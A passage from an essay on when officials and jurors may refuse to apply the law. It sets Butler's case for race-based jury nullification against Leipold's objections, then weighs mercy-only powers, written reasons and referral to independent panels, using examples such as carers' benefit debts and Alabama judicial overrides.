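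Hreno is less worried that the instruction would cause anarchy. He notes that Maryland and Indiana, whose constitutions make jurors judges of the law, are not known for lawless juries, though he admits he has no figures. The comparison may not tell us much, because Maryland's wording did not change verdicts in Horowitz's experiment. A stronger instruction might have effects that have not appeared in Maryland.

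### Butler and Leipold

When Paul Butler was a prosecutor in Washington, DC, colleagues warned him that some Black jurors would not send guilty Black defendants to prison. He later argued in *Racially Based Jury Nullification* (1995) that these jurors were often right.

He thought Black Americans had less reason to defer to laws that fell heavily on them, because they were a minority who could be outvoted. He also thought Black communities would often be better off with a nonviolent offender at home than in prison. Jurors could already act on these views without waiting for a legislature.

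Butler wanted jurors to convict people guilty of violent crimes such as murder and rape, but to presume in favour of acquittal for nonviolent, victimless offences such as drug possession. Theft fell in between, so a juror might spare a poor woman who stole from Tiffany's, but not if she stole from her neighbour.

Andrew Leipold, another law professor, replied in *The Dangers of Race-Based Jury Nullification* (1996). He objected, among other things, that jurors cannot do the weighing Butler asks of them. They hear evidence about one alleged crime and usually learn little about the defendant's past or what would happen if he went free. A juror who acquits a defendant to help the community may therefore not know that the defendant has repeatedly harmed it.

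Leipold also objected to encouraging jurors to decide by race. If Black jurors may acquit out of concern for their own community, it becomes harder to condemn white jurors who claim to be doing the same. Butler's limits would exclude the acquittals in the Till case, because murder is violent and white Mississippians were not a powerless minority. But jurors can keep their reasons secret, so nobody can enforce those limits, and each juror would have to apply them honestly even to defendants he might sympathise with.

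One could drop race from the plan and ask jurors who think the drug laws are unjust to acquit anyone charged with drug possession. That would answer the objection about race, though not the one about missing information. It would also give up part of Butler's purpose, because he wanted to help the people who bore most of the burden of these laws and had the least power to change them.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether politics offers a realistic alternative. Leipold's concerns would seem decisive to many people if Black voters could get an unfair sentencing law repealed within a year or two. But if repeal might take decades, asking a juror to convict in the meantime means asking him to help impose punishments he has good reason to think unjust, although the lack of a good alternative doesn't make him better informed.

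### Mercy but not severity

An institution could let overseers make an outcome more lenient but never harsher. Criminal juries already work roughly like this, since only their acquittals are final. In Alabama, about nine out of ten judges' overrides in capital cases imposed the death penalty, and such a rule would have prevented them.

Letting overseers only be more lenient than the recommendation answers the objection that they will punish people more than the law or the recommendation would. It doesn't prevent favouritism. The jury in the Till case needed only the power to acquit, and a caseworker could harm a group he dislikes by sparing everyone else. The democratic objection also remains, because cancelling debts changes Parliament's rule just as increasing them would.

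In some decisions, it is also unclear which choice is lenient. When Allegheny County's call screeners override a high risk score, they may spare a family an intrusive investigation, but they may also leave a child in danger.

### Written reasons

Requiring a written reason for each refusal would help reduce unequal treatment. A supervisor could see that one caseworker had cancelled a debt because the excess was under £5, and ask why another had charged a carer with the same excess. If the department published the reasons without names, Parliament could also learn where its rule produces unjust results.

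A reason is useful only if it is informative, and Kentucky's judges could satisfy their law's requirement by writing just "flight risk". Even a detailed reason may be a pretext, so auditors would still need to check whether officials apply it equally to different groups. An official who writes that Parliament's rule is unjust has explained his refusal, but he has not shown why his view should prevail over Parliament's.

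Written reasons also make refusal riskier. An official who opposes an abusive government may not want to put his objection on file, and the juror in *Williams* was removed from the jury after explaining his. But as Leipold noted in *Rethinking Jury Nullification* (1996), the rules that shield conscientious acquittals from review also shield mistaken ones. An institution cannot fully protect refusers through secrecy and also check whether their refusals are justified.

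### Sending the case elsewhere

A third possibility is to let the overseer pause an outcome and refer the case to another body, such as an independent panel. The caseworker would decide only whether the 15p carer's case should be reviewed, and the panel would decide whether she should pay. One panel could hear all such cases and treat them alike, and Parliament could set out in law when it may cancel a debt.

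This answers much of the worry about unelected individuals making up their own rules, and it limits the damage from a wrong refusal. But the panel would see only the cases that caseworkers chose to send, so prejudice could still affect who gets a hearing. The panel would also need authority to make exceptions to the earnings limit.

The panel could also receive more cases than it can handle. If caseworkers referred 5% of the people who owed money because of their earnings in June 2025, it would receive about 4,700 cases, far more than the handful of waivers the department grants. Unless the department suspended collection while a case was waiting, a carer might repay the whole debt before the panel considered the case.

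Referral also checks rulers only to the extent that the panel is independent of them. A minister who can appoint and dismiss its members may not need to worry about officials who refuse, because their objections will go to people he chose.
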